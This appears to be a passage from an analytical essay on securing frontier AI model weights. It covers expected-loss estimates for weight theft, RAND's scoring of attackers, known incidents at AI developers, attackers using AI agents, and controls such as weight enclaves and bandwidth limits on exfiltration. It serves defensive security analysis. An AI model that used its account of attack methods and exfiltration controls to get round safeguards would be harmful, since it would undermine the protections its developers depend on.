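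The best-documented extreme losses are larger still. Clare and Coggeshall cite filings in which UnitedHealth expected the 2024 ransomware attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare to cost more than $2.5 billion, about 500 times IBM's average cost per breach. A 2025 attack that stopped production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the company $220 million directly, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre put the total economic loss at over £1.9 billion. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that another 2025 attack cost the retailer Marks & Spencer an estimated £300 million in operating profit. NotPetya, destructive software that the Russian military released in Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world and may have been the most expensive attack of all. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion.

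Large losses are also more common at larger companies. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 24 per cent of claims from companies with at least $2 billion in revenue reached $5 million, against 0.7 per cent of claims from smaller ones. Cyentia found that for companies with revenue above $10 billion, the median loss was $2.2 million, but one incident in twenty cost more than $266 million. The median for all firms is therefore a poor basis for a frontier developer's budget, because it includes smaller companies and doesn't reflect rare, very large losses.

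The estimate can change a lot depending on which average is used. Cyentia estimates that a typical firm has a 9.3 per cent chance of an incident in the next year. Multiplying that by the median loss of $603,000 gives an expected loss of about $56,000 a year, while multiplying it by the mean loss of $14 million gives $1.3 million. The mean is the right one to use, because an expected loss has to include rare disasters in proportion to how often they occur.

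Analysts with few disasters to study often fit a curve to the smaller losses and extend it. They commonly use the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses form a bell curve. The lognormal curve through Cyentia's median and 95th percentile has a mean of about $11 million, fairly close to the reported $14 million, and implies that one incident in a thousand costs more than $1 billion. This estimate is sensible for the incidents in Cyentia's database, but applying it to stolen weights also requires assuming that losses from such thefts follow the same curve.

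### Why stolen customer records are a poor guide

A company that loses customer records has to find out what happened, notify the people affected and deal with lawsuits, and some customers leave. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) attributes 63 per cent of breach costs to lost business and to detecting and escalating the incident. If ransomware locks its systems, the company also loses sales until it restores them. Verizon found losses from interrupted business in only about a tenth of claims, but those losses made up about 22 per cent of the cost.

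Most of these costs would be small or absent if someone copied a model's weights. The developer would still have its own copy, and its service would keep running. It would have no customers to notify unless their data was stolen too. Backups, which can help a ransomware victim recover, would not undo the theft, and the developer could not cancel the weights the way a bank cancels and replaces a stolen card number.

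The studies would therefore record such a theft badly or not at all. Verizon sorts losses into payments to the attacker, interrupted business, response and recovery, and liability to others. None of these includes the value of a secret that a competitor now has. If the service kept running and nobody sued, the claim might include only the investigators' bill, which has a median of about $25,000. Clare and Coggeshall would leave the theft out because they count only incidents that affected at least 10,000 people.

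Using the closest category in Cyentia's data doesn't give a reliable estimate of the loss from stolen model weights. By 2024, the median loss was $1.3 million for an intrusion and $6,900 for accidental disclosures and misuse by insiders. An engineer's theft of a frontier model's weights would fall into the category with the $6,900 median.

IBM now collects figures on attacks against AI systems. The most expensive kind in 2026 cost an average of $6.07 million, according to Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026). In those incidents, attackers got a model to reveal sensitive data from its training, so the loss is closer to that of an ordinary data breach than to the loss of a model.

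Breach studies contain some evidence about harm to outsiders. Companies with economic links to the victim of a cyberattack together lose, on average, 44 per cent as much as the victim does, according to research described by the trade site CIO Dive. A developer could add that share to its own loss to account for suppliers and business partners, but the total would still leave out people later harmed by someone using the stolen model.

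### Trade secrets and stolen cryptocurrency

Trade-secret theft is a better comparison, because the victim keeps the asset and loses only its exclusive use. In 2011, an employee of American Superconductor (AMSC), which made control systems for wind turbines, gave its software to Sinovel, a Chinese turbine manufacturer and AMSC's largest customer. The US Justice Department said that AMSC lost more than $1 billion in shareholder value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. The court that sentenced Sinovel in 2018 put the loss at more than $550 million. Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million.

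The highest of these figures is more than 17 times the lowest, although all three concern one well-investigated theft. They differ because they measure different things. The fall in AMSC's shares, for instance, also reflects the loss of its main customer, which had stopped accepting deliveries. Jury awards can be even less stable. In 2022, a Virginia jury ordered a competitor to pay the software company Appian $2 billion, but an appeals court threw out the award two years later.

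Under American federal law, a court can award the owner's actual loss plus any further gain the thief made, or it can set a reasonable royalty. For weights, these methods could produce very different amounts. If the thief's gain is the training cost it avoided, the published estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra are a starting point. If the court looks at the developer's lost advantage, the loss depends on how soon the model becomes outdated. The hypothetical developer in the earlier example would lose $0.67 billion on average.

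Court cases are also a selective record, because the owner has to discover the theft, identify the thief and find a court that can make the thief pay. If a foreign intelligence service copied weights unnoticed, the owner could do none of these. Even a successful claim compensates only the owner, so the award doesn't measure harm to the public.

Cryptocurrency also resembles weights in that the victim often cannot reverse the theft. In February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. That theft cost about a twelfth as much as the 100 extreme incidents in Cyentia's five-year study combined. The Bybit theft is good evidence that a state will steal a digital asset worth over $1 billion if it can.

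Bybit's loss was much easier to calculate than the loss from stolen model weights would be. Ether always has a market price, and the exchange lost exactly what the thieves gained and was able to replace the coins. Weights have no market price, and the thief's gain may be far smaller or larger than the developer's loss. Thieves also can't take more coins than an exchange holds, whereas a stolen model can go on causing harm for as long as someone runs it.

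### An expected loss for stolen weights

With these comparisons, a developer's CISO can try to estimate the expected loss from weight theft. Let *p* be the chance each year that someone steals the weights and *C* the commercial loss if they do. Let *q* be the chance that the theft leads to a disaster that would not otherwise have happened, and *H* the disaster's harm to outsiders. The expected loss per year is then *p* × (*C* + *q* × *H*).

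The table uses $0.67 billion for *C* and varies the other three inputs. All four are illustrative. A $1 trillion disaster would be enormous, but it would still cost much less than the Covid-19 pandemic did.

| Chance of theft per year | Developer's loss only | Adding a 1-in-1,000 chance of $100 billion in harm | Adding a 1-in-100 chance of $1 trillion in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.67 million | $0.77 million | $10.7 million |
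| 1% | $6.7 million | $7.7 million | $107 million |
| 10% | $67 million | $77 million | $1.07 billion |

The largest result is about 1,600 times the smallest. Changing the probability of theft accounts for a factor of 100, and the assumptions about harm to outsiders account for most of the rest. Outsiders' expected losses equal 15 per cent of the developer's in the middle column, where leaving them out would barely change the estimate, but are 15 times the developer's in the last column.

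If all nine results are equally plausible, the expected loss is their mean, $149 million, rather than the middle result, $7.7 million. About four-fifths of that mean comes from the bottom right-hand cell, so the estimate depends mostly on the combination of assumptions with the least evidence.

The probability of theft is hard to estimate precisely from past incidents. Cyentia's figure of 9.3 per cent covers incidents of every kind at a typical firm. The figure for weight theft at a frontier developer could be lower, because this is a much more specific event, or higher, because frontier developers attract more capable attackers. RAND's count of one or perhaps two leaked models is too small to determine which.

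A record with no thefts would not show that the risk is low. Suppose that five developers had each operated for four years without a theft. If the true chance of theft were 14 per cent a year for each of them, they would have a 5 per cent chance of such a record. By the usual statistical standard, 20 company-years without a theft cannot rule out a risk that high. Ruling out a risk of just 1 per cent a year would take about 300 company-years, by which time the models and the attackers would have changed completely. These figures also assume that the developers would notice every theft.

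### How insurers and banks price rare events

Insurers could reply that none of this is unusual. They price hurricanes and earthquakes that may not have happened in living memory, and they do it without averaging past claims. Verisk, which builds catastrophe models, simulates a wide range of events in many regions and arrives at an expected insured loss of $171 billion a year worldwide. It presents the number as a long-term benchmark, not a prediction for any particular year. A developer could likewise divide a theft into stages, ask specialists how likely each one is, and simulate the results, which would be much better than borrowing IBM's average.

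The reply mostly holds for the developer's commercial loss. The company knows its revenue and when its next model is due, and it has seen what happens to its prices when rivals catch up. Its estimate might still be wrong by a factor of ten, but the pump company's CISO had similar trouble valuing her drawings. Estimating this loss differs from ordinary security in degree, because the usual method gives a rough answer that the company can improve.

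The reply is weaker for harm to outsiders. A hurricane model combines physics with weather records and details of the insured buildings, and modellers can check it against each new season. There is no comparable record of disasters caused by stolen AI models. Attackers, unlike hurricanes, also respond to defences. Specialists can still estimate the probability of each stage, but if their estimates vary as widely as the inputs in the table, a simulation will only reproduce the disagreement. In that case, the usual method gives no usable answer even when applied competently, which is a difference in kind by the test this comparison uses.

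Insurers also have protections that a developer lacks. They spread risk over many customers, cap what they pay and refuse some risks. Verizon found that the largest claims for attacks through software suppliers exceeded $100 million, and those figures were policy limits, so the victims' real losses were higher. When the drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion for losses from the NotPetya cyberattack, insurers refused to pay, arguing that it was an act of war. Merck won in the New Jersey courts, and the remaining insurers settled. Lloyd's of London has since required its insurers to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Caps and exclusions limit what an insurer pays, but they don't reduce the harm if a stolen model contributes to a disaster.

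Under the international banking rules known as Basel II, regulators let large banks build their own models of losses from fraud, system failures and similar events, including losses so severe that they should occur only once in a thousand years. No bank had enough data to estimate such rare losses, so banks combined their own loss data with other banks' data and experts' scenarios. The results varied so much between banks that regulators lost confidence in them. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets the rules, replaced the models with a formula based on a bank's income and past losses. A similar formula for an AI developer that had never detected a theft would depend only on the company's income, however dangerous its AI models were.

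## Listing who might attack

The pump company's CISO named ransomware gangs, a rival and an angry employee as likely attackers, and put foreign intelligence services near the bottom of her list. A frontier developer's CISO would list much the same attackers, but would also have to judge how far each could get and whether intelligence services belong at the top.

### How RAND scored the attackers

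The most detailed public answer is a table in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. It lists 38 attack methods in nine categories, with a score from 1 to 5 for each method and grade of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation by an attacker of that grade has at most a 20 per cent chance of success. Each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 per cent.

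The scores are expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people, including the eight security staff from frontier companies, six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. The rest were other senior staff from frontier companies or independent AI experts. RAND asked for estimates, showed the experts a draft of the scores, and then held workshops where they could argue about them. Most commented on fewer than half of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND calls each score a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average. RAND disregarded opinions that the evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a method was infeasible for attackers who had already used it several times.

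The table below converts three of RAND's rows into chances of success. The last row is a count across all 38 methods.

| Method | OC1: amateurs | OC2: lone professionals | OC3: syndicates, insiders | OC4: states, standard operations | OC5: states, top priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff | 40–60% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
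| Getting a spy hired | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Number of methods with a chance above 60% | 0 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 29 |

Eleven methods pass the 60 per cent mark between OC2 and OC3, and another eleven between OC4 and OC5. Only five do so between OC3 and OC4, the step from criminals to states. By this count, an ordinary state operation is not much more capable than a good criminal one, and a state's top-priority operation is far more capable than either. Still, nine of the 38 methods, including armed break-ins and placing spies, have the lowest score for every grade up to OC3 and a higher score for states (RAND's text gives the number as eight).

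These figures differ from the chances of losing the weights. RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic security, and a frontier developer should do better. It also counted a method as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, and a theft may take several such steps. Three steps with a 70 per cent chance each give the whole operation a 34 per cent chance of success. Repeated attempts raise the odds, and ten independent attempts with a 20 per cent chance each have an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. States have the resources to make many attempts. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies ran 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011.

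The experts mostly agreed about digital attacks and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about spies, suppliers and physical access, and about what states can do. The scores that matter most to the dispute over frontier security are therefore the least certain.

RAND suspects that its scores are too low, partly because the public record omits many state operations. It also warns against judging an attack by its price. A flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already has it can use it again for much less. RAND mostly assumed that the attacker was a foreign state working in secret. A developer whose own government is willing to spy on or raid companies at home would find it much harder to defend itself.

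### The record at AI developers

Five known cases give some idea of who has actually taken things from AI developers.

| Developer and date | What the person obtained | Who it was |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Files on AI chips and supercomputers | An employee |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Staff discussions of how its technology works | An outsider, apparently acting alone |
| Meta, 2023 | Weights of LLaMA | Unknown, after Meta shared the weights with researchers |
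| Mistral, 2024 | Weights of an older model | A customer's employee |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Use of Mythos Preview | Contractors at outside vendors |

Only the Meta and Mistral cases involved weights, and neither required breaking into the developer's servers. Meta was giving LLaMA to approved researchers, and about a week after the release someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked the model.

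The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had entered an internal messaging forum at OpenAI early in 2023 and copied know-how from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

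The best-documented case is Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who worked on the software for its AI data centres. He began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Prosecutors cited more than 500 files at trial, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives more than 1,000, from a later version of the indictment. The files covered chip designs, networking equipment and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. During this period a Chinese start-up offered Ding a senior post, and in 2023 he founded another. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting his company, he had an intern use his Google badge so he would seem to be in the office.

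Ding is hard to classify because he could belong under employees or under foreign governments. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of both trade-secret theft and economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that he would help the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to 12 months less a day for the trade-secret theft. The US government then imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

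For the CISO, the court's distinction matters less than the access Ding had. An employee can steal material for himself and later offer it to a company or a government, and she has to stop the copying before anyone knows who will end up with the material. RAND's experts increasingly agreed that insiders are a major risk. RAND's benchmark for the second security level is not meant to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

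In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed misuse by insiders who worked for other companies. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model, and used it to run models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to a limited group because of its hacking ability. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), this access was available for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took model weights or customer data.

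Bloomberg had reported in April that members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The group guessed the model's address from Anthropic's naming habits, which it knew from a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to rate AI answers. It used Mythos only for simple jobs such as building websites, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. This may be the same incident that Anthropic described. Both accounts involve vendors, but in Anthropic's, contractors obtained a key through a flaw.

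The vendors also cast doubt on one of RAND's scores. RAND gave even a crime syndicate at most a 20 per cent chance of getting a spy hired. But Anthropic has acknowledged that, before April 2026, a hostile person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people used the human-feedback platforms these vendors staffed, and that the vendors, not Anthropic, did the vetting. Those jobs gave access to a model's answers but not its weights, so RAND's score may still be right for weight theft. For misuse of the model, though, the CISO's list of insiders has to include the vendors' workers as well as the company's own employees.

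### Why silence is weak evidence

The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts writes for governments, found no publicly confirmed theft of a closed model's weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have emerged since. The leaks at Meta and Mistral are consistent with this finding if "theft" means taking weights that the developer had not shared with anyone.

A ransomware gang announces itself because it wants money, but an intelligence service that copied a model would gain nothing by admitting it, and the developer would still have its own copy. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Most long-running intrusions of this kind go undiscovered for years. A developer that finds one may keep quiet about it, as OpenAI did for more than a year.

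Current defences may also be too weak to detect such a theft. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, that both companies are at or just below SL3. If so, their defences cannot reliably stop a standard state operation and might not detect one.

The less likely a theft is to become public, the less a CISO should be reassured by hearing of none. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state has already stolen a closed model. Hearing nothing should lower her estimate to about 1 per cent if such a theft would become public nine times out of ten, but only to about 8 per cent if it would become public one time in five.

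The absence of public reports is better evidence against some kinds of theft than others. If a thief had published the weights of a leading closed model, thousands of people would have downloaded them, as they did with LLaMA. A company selling a stolen model as its own would also risk discovery, since customers could compare its answers with the original's. Chinese developers' heavy use of distillation suggests that they don't have the weights, because they would have little reason to collect a model's answers by the million if they did. This evidence doesn't apply to an intelligence service that keeps a copy for its own use.

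The five known cases mostly involve insiders, contractors and other people with some legitimate access, so a CISO would be right to worry about such people. But the record is a poor guide to the threat from foreign states, because it contains only cases that someone noticed and made public. A CISO who ranked attackers by this record would put insiders at the top and might leave states off the list.

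### Other companies that states attack

The states that want frontier models' weights also attack many other companies, although people who consider frontier security a new kind of job often point to those states as the reason. In 2023, hackers in China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to read the email of senior American officials, and the State Department noticed before Microsoft did. Later that year, Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the mailboxes of Microsoft executives.

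Chip makers and defence contractors have had designs stolen. According to the Dutch newspaper NRC, a group linked to China was inside the network of the chip maker NXP from late 2017 until early 2020. In 2016, a Chinese businessman pleaded guilty in an American court to helping hackers steal data on military aircraft from Boeing and other contractors. More recently, Anthropic caught a group using Claude to help steal from drone manufacturers, and linked the group to Russian espionage. The group exported mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts, took the software kit for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how the system was built.

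North Korea steals from cryptocurrency exchanges for money, as its theft from Bybit showed. It also places its people inside companies that hold no secrets it wants. In 2025, an American court sentenced a woman in Arizona for helping North Korean workers get remote technology jobs at more than 300 US companies, where they earned wages for the regime. A North Korean worker also got a job at KnowBe4, which sells security training. RAND rated getting a spy hired as something mainly states can do, but the victims need not be strategic targets.

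State attackers do not make frontier developers unique. The ordinary procedure can also handle this step, because a competent CISO who has read the public record would put states at the top of the list. She would struggle to estimate how likely an attack is, since that depends on a foreign government's priorities, and the best information may be classified. Defence contractors have the same problem, and their governments brief them on threats. If a frontier developer can get similar help, then by the test for a difference in kind, listing its attackers differs from ordinary cybersecurity only in degree.

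Ordinary security can fail against states. Microsoft, NXP and Boeing had large security teams and still lost something. The usual remedy is to expel the intruder and repair the damage, as Microsoft could by replacing its signing key, but that does little good once someone has copied the weights.

### What AI does for attackers and defenders

When RAND published its grades of attackers in 2024, an attacker without skill had to hire someone who had it, so money and skill went together. AI agents can now supply some of that skill cheaply.

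Two RAND studies offer the clearest comparison. In the earlier one, volunteers tried to break into deliberately vulnerable practice systems using chatbots available in August 2025. They had eight hours, and some had a background in cybersecurity, but they almost never solved the harder tasks. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference. In the later study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to Claude Code, a programming agent, with two of Anthropic's 2026 models. The agent solved every task in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process got stuck.

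The two studies are not directly comparable, because the researchers ran the agents themselves instead of giving them to new volunteers. The practice systems also had no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can notice an attack and respond. They add that the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview suggest that the institute's simulated networks may also soon be too easy to measure progress. Clearing such a network shows that an agent can exploit weaknesses, but not that it can stay hidden from an alert security team for months.

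Evidence from real attacks is less controlled. Anthropic describes campaigns it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state groups and individuals. A Russian espionage group used agents to check whether security products recognised its tools and to rewrite any that were recognised. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private, went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

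Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical. It can also see only what attackers do with its own models. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, so the cases involving it are better evidence that AI speeds up capable criminals than that it makes amateurs capable. Anthropic's other examples, such as a lone political activist who attacked many victims with stolen API keys, are more direct evidence about amateurs.

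An attacker may not have to pay for the AI. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a tool that Symantec, a security company, captured with a decoy server. The tool looks for AI models that their owners have left open to the internet and uses them to plan and carry out attacks, taking up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Symantec's researchers found nothing new in the individual techniques, but they think combining them in one agent lowers the skill needed for a broad campaign. They did not run the captured instructions, so how well the tool works is unknown.

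Defenders use the same models. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* (2026). Anthropic's Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, The Next Web reports. Each repair protects everyone who installs the update, including frontier developers. These developers can also use a new model to search their own systems for flaws before outsiders have access to the model.

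But once a flaw is found, someone still has to write the repair and every user has to install it, while an attacker needs only one system without it. AI may therefore help well-run companies and hurt badly run ones. It also does little against methods that don't depend on software. Even if Mythos had repaired every flaw in Google's network, Ding would still have had permission to open his files.

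No one has measured both effects in the same test, so it is unclear which side gains more. Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that novices can break into many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon.

### Whether the 2024 grades still hold

The definitions of the grades still hold. One person with a few days and $1,000 is still OC1, whatever software they use, and RAND kept the same five grades in its 2026 study of algorithmic insights. The scores have held up less well. RAND presented them as estimates of what was feasible at the time and marked seven methods as likely to change very rapidly, including tricking staff and all five attacks specific to AI. It did not mark the discovery of unknown flaws in ordinary software, where Mythos Preview has since made a big difference. The 2026 study does not establish how much the scores have changed, because its experts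 met in May 2025, before the agents that Sperisen and colleagues tested existed.

RAND generally placed a safeguard in the lowest security level whose matching attacker scored above 1 for the attack that the safeguard prevents. If AI raised an amateur's chance of finding an unknown flaw from 15 to 25 per cent, the amateur's score would rise from 1 to 2, and under this rule the safeguards against that attack would belong in SL1 instead of SL2. A company could therefore keep every safeguard on the 2024 list for its level and no longer be able to stop the attackers that the level is meant to stop.

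The scores have probably risen most for software attacks by weak attackers. Top-priority state operations already had more than an 80 per cent chance with 20 of the 38 methods, which leaves little room for improvement. AI also doesn't provide a team for an armed break-in or much of the money for a bribe. Until someone repeats RAND's exercise, a cautious CISO could raise the table's software-attack scores by one grade for amateurs and lone professionals, and leave the scores for bribery and break-ins unchanged. One grade is a guess, and better defences may offset part of the increase.

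The pump company's CISO should make the same correction. The attackers who gain most from AI agents are the ones she already worries about, and they can now try to attack many more companies with little extra effort.

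## Choosing the controls

A frontier developer's CISO can start from a published list of controls against criminals and insiders. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) contains 262 of them, adapted from SP 800-53, the same NIST catalogue that the pump company's CISO uses. RAND chose them to counter 31 attack methods it considers highly feasible, and it expects that a company can phase them in within six to 12 months.

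This supports the view that protecting a model is a standard job, at least up to SL3, but the timetable may be optimistic. RAND (2024) had already urged developers to adopt seven measures, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, authorising fewer people to use them and running programmes against insider threats. It judged that developers could adopt all seven within a year, but found none in wide use. A later press report put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so even leading developers may have needed longer than that.

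### How a general catalogue fits an AI company

NIST wrote SP 800-53 for all kinds of organisations, so many of its controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in. One control requires two people to authorise certain actions, which the organisation chooses. A bank might fill in large payments. Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft standard for SL5 uses the same catalogue, fill in operations on the most sensitive models and on the keys that encrypt them. An engineer who wants to copy the weights would need a second authorised person to approve the request. The company can also split a key between two people so that neither can decrypt the weights alone. NIST suggests rotating these duties, which makes it harder for two employees to plan a theft together.

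Another control allows a computer to run only programs on an approved list, whereas most office computers run any program that their security software doesn't recognise as harmful. This is fairly easy to do on a server that only runs one model, but on a researcher's computer the list would be long and change every day.

A third control is to prevent exfiltration and test whether the prevention works. Security staff might plant a large dummy file on a server and try to smuggle it out. NIST's suggestions include watching for unusual volumes of outgoing traffic and for data hidden inside innocent-looking files. The catalogue also covers insider-threat programmes, in which security, legal and personnel staff share information. NIST says some insider crimes are preceded by a pattern of disgruntled behaviour or conflict with colleagues, which a security team looking only at computer logs would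 miss. It also warns that using personnel records this way raises serious privacy concerns.

All four controls would make sense at the pump company. The main differences at a frontier developer are how much they cost and how strictly the company has to apply them.

NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI through overlays, which are sets of adjustments for a particular kind of system. NIST (2026) has outlined an overview and four overlays, one of them for AI developers, and hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The first overlay covers predictive AI. Its examples are a company that forecasts when machines will need maintenance, as the pump company might well do, and one that screens job applicants.

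These overlays assume that an organisation already has the controls NIST prescribes for systems of moderate impact. That baseline seems sensible for a maintenance forecast but low for the data centres used to train frontier models, which FAI describes as a distinct class of infrastructure because so much value is concentrated in them. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and intends to revisit it, so the volume for developers may start from a higher baseline.

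Other government guidance is also at an early stage. A draft of NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) compares threats with existing safeguards but makes only basic recommendations. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include strict lists of permitted network connections, and the agencies single out the copying of weights as a concern.

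### Buildings, chips and staff for SL5

The SL5 draft has 43 controls, all but one from SP 800-53. It is shorter than the SL3 standard because Thiergart and colleagues began with requirements that take years to prepare. A complete version would add most of the controls that existing high-security systems have.

| | SL3 standard | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Organised criminals and insiders | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |
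| Controls listed | 262 | 43, limited to those with long preparation times |
| Timetable | Six to 12 months | Option available by 2028 or 2029, then six months to activate |
| Main sources | SP 800-53 | SP 800-53 and US intelligence rules for secure buildings |

SP 800-53 has no direct equivalent of the construction rules that Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 needs. They take the rules from ICD 705, a US intelligence directive on rooms where people handle secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling have to form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops a stranger from following an employee in. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed inside.

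The rooms also need shielding, because computers give off faint radio signals that a nearby spy may be able to turn back into data. Racks that hold the most sensitive models need shielding of 100 decibels, which cuts a signal's power to one ten-billionth. A company would struggle to add all this to a finished data centre, where cables and cooling pipes already pass through the walls.

The chips take just as long. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can block the rest of the computer from accessing their memory, run only approved code, encrypt what they send to other chips and detect physical tampering. Chip designers have to include these features before tapeout, when they send the finished design to the factory. A developer that asks for them afterwards has to wait for a later generation. The pump company's CISO would compare products already on sale, but a frontier developer's CISO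 has to persuade a manufacturer to build a new one.

Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of sensitivity for staff roles, from ordinary office jobs to the custodians who handle weights. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and for the top two levels the company also interviews the employee and their references. Only custodians may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and two must always be present. Staffing one room around the clock would therefore take at least nine custodians working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays or illness.

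A private company can't reproduce the vetting behind a government clearance, because it can check only the records it may lawfully see. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may also restrict how closely it can monitor its staff. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5 without government help.

Reviewing software also takes a long time. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reports that leading AI developers' codebases can contain billions of lines. If a reviewer checks 1,000 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year, a billion lines would take 500 reviewer-years, and the code would change in the meantime. AI can speed up the review, but the developer then has to trust the reviewing model.

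Replacing outside software with new internal tools would reduce the number of suppliers a spy could work through. However, internal tools have fewer users than popular public ones, so their flaws may go unnoticed for longer. Hiring many engineers to build the tools also increases the number of insiders who could pose a threat.

### Keeping a file secret while thousands of chips use it

Model weights are harder to lock up than secrets that are rarely needed, such as the pump company's backup drawings, which it could keep on a disk in a safe. Weights have to be in the memory of every machine that answers customers' questions, because the model computes each word of its answer from them. The developer therefore has to prevent the theft of many copies that are in constant use and connected in some way to the internet.

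Banks have solved a smaller version of this problem. They keep important encryption keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant boxes that use a key on request but never release it. An attacker who takes over the bank's computer can use the box to sign payments, but can't copy the key and sign payments elsewhere. A key takes up a few dozen bytes and signing is a quick calculation, so the box can be small. Weights take up terabytes, and running a frontier model can occupy racks of the most powerful chips, so a similar box for weights would need to contain the chips as well.

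A developer can apply the same principle by restricting the interface, meaning the set of things people and programs can ask the system to do. Customers already have a narrow interface, since they send and receive text. Employees usually have a much wider one, which a developer can narrow by replacing access to the file with a short list of approved operations, such as running a test or starting a training job.

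Thiergart and colleagues take this furthest with "weight enclaves," isolated parts of an internal network that has no connection to the outside world. Researchers write their code outside the enclave. The company tests and signs the code, the enclave checks the signature and runs the code on the model, and the results come back through a controlled connection. Nobody can type commands directly into a machine that holds the weights. Experiments that don't need the weights run elsewhere on the internal network, under looser rules.

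### How long 2 terabytes take to leave

The controlled connection can also be kept slow so that large files take longer to leave. A 2-terabyte set of weights would take about 4.4 hours to leave at 1 gigabit a second, and about 185 days at 1 megabit a second.

| What the thief wants | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 20-character password | 160 bits | Under a millionth of a second | Under a thousandth of a second |
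| A page describing a design idea | 24,000 bits | Under a thousandth of a second | About 0.02 seconds |
| 2 terabytes of weights | 16 trillion bits | About 4.4 hours | About 185 days |

In this respect, weights are easier to protect than most secrets. No practical limit on transfer speed would stop someone from stealing a password, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that a design idea might leak in a conversation. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware at the boundary of each enclave to enforce the limit, so that it still holds if an attacker controls the software without being noticed.

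A slow theft also gets the thief an older model. In the earlier example with a seven-month lag, a theft on release day cost the developer $3.5 billion. If the copying began that day and took 185 days, the developer's remaining advantage would be worth only about $60 million by the time the thief had the complete file. The possible harm to outsiders would not have shrunk with it.

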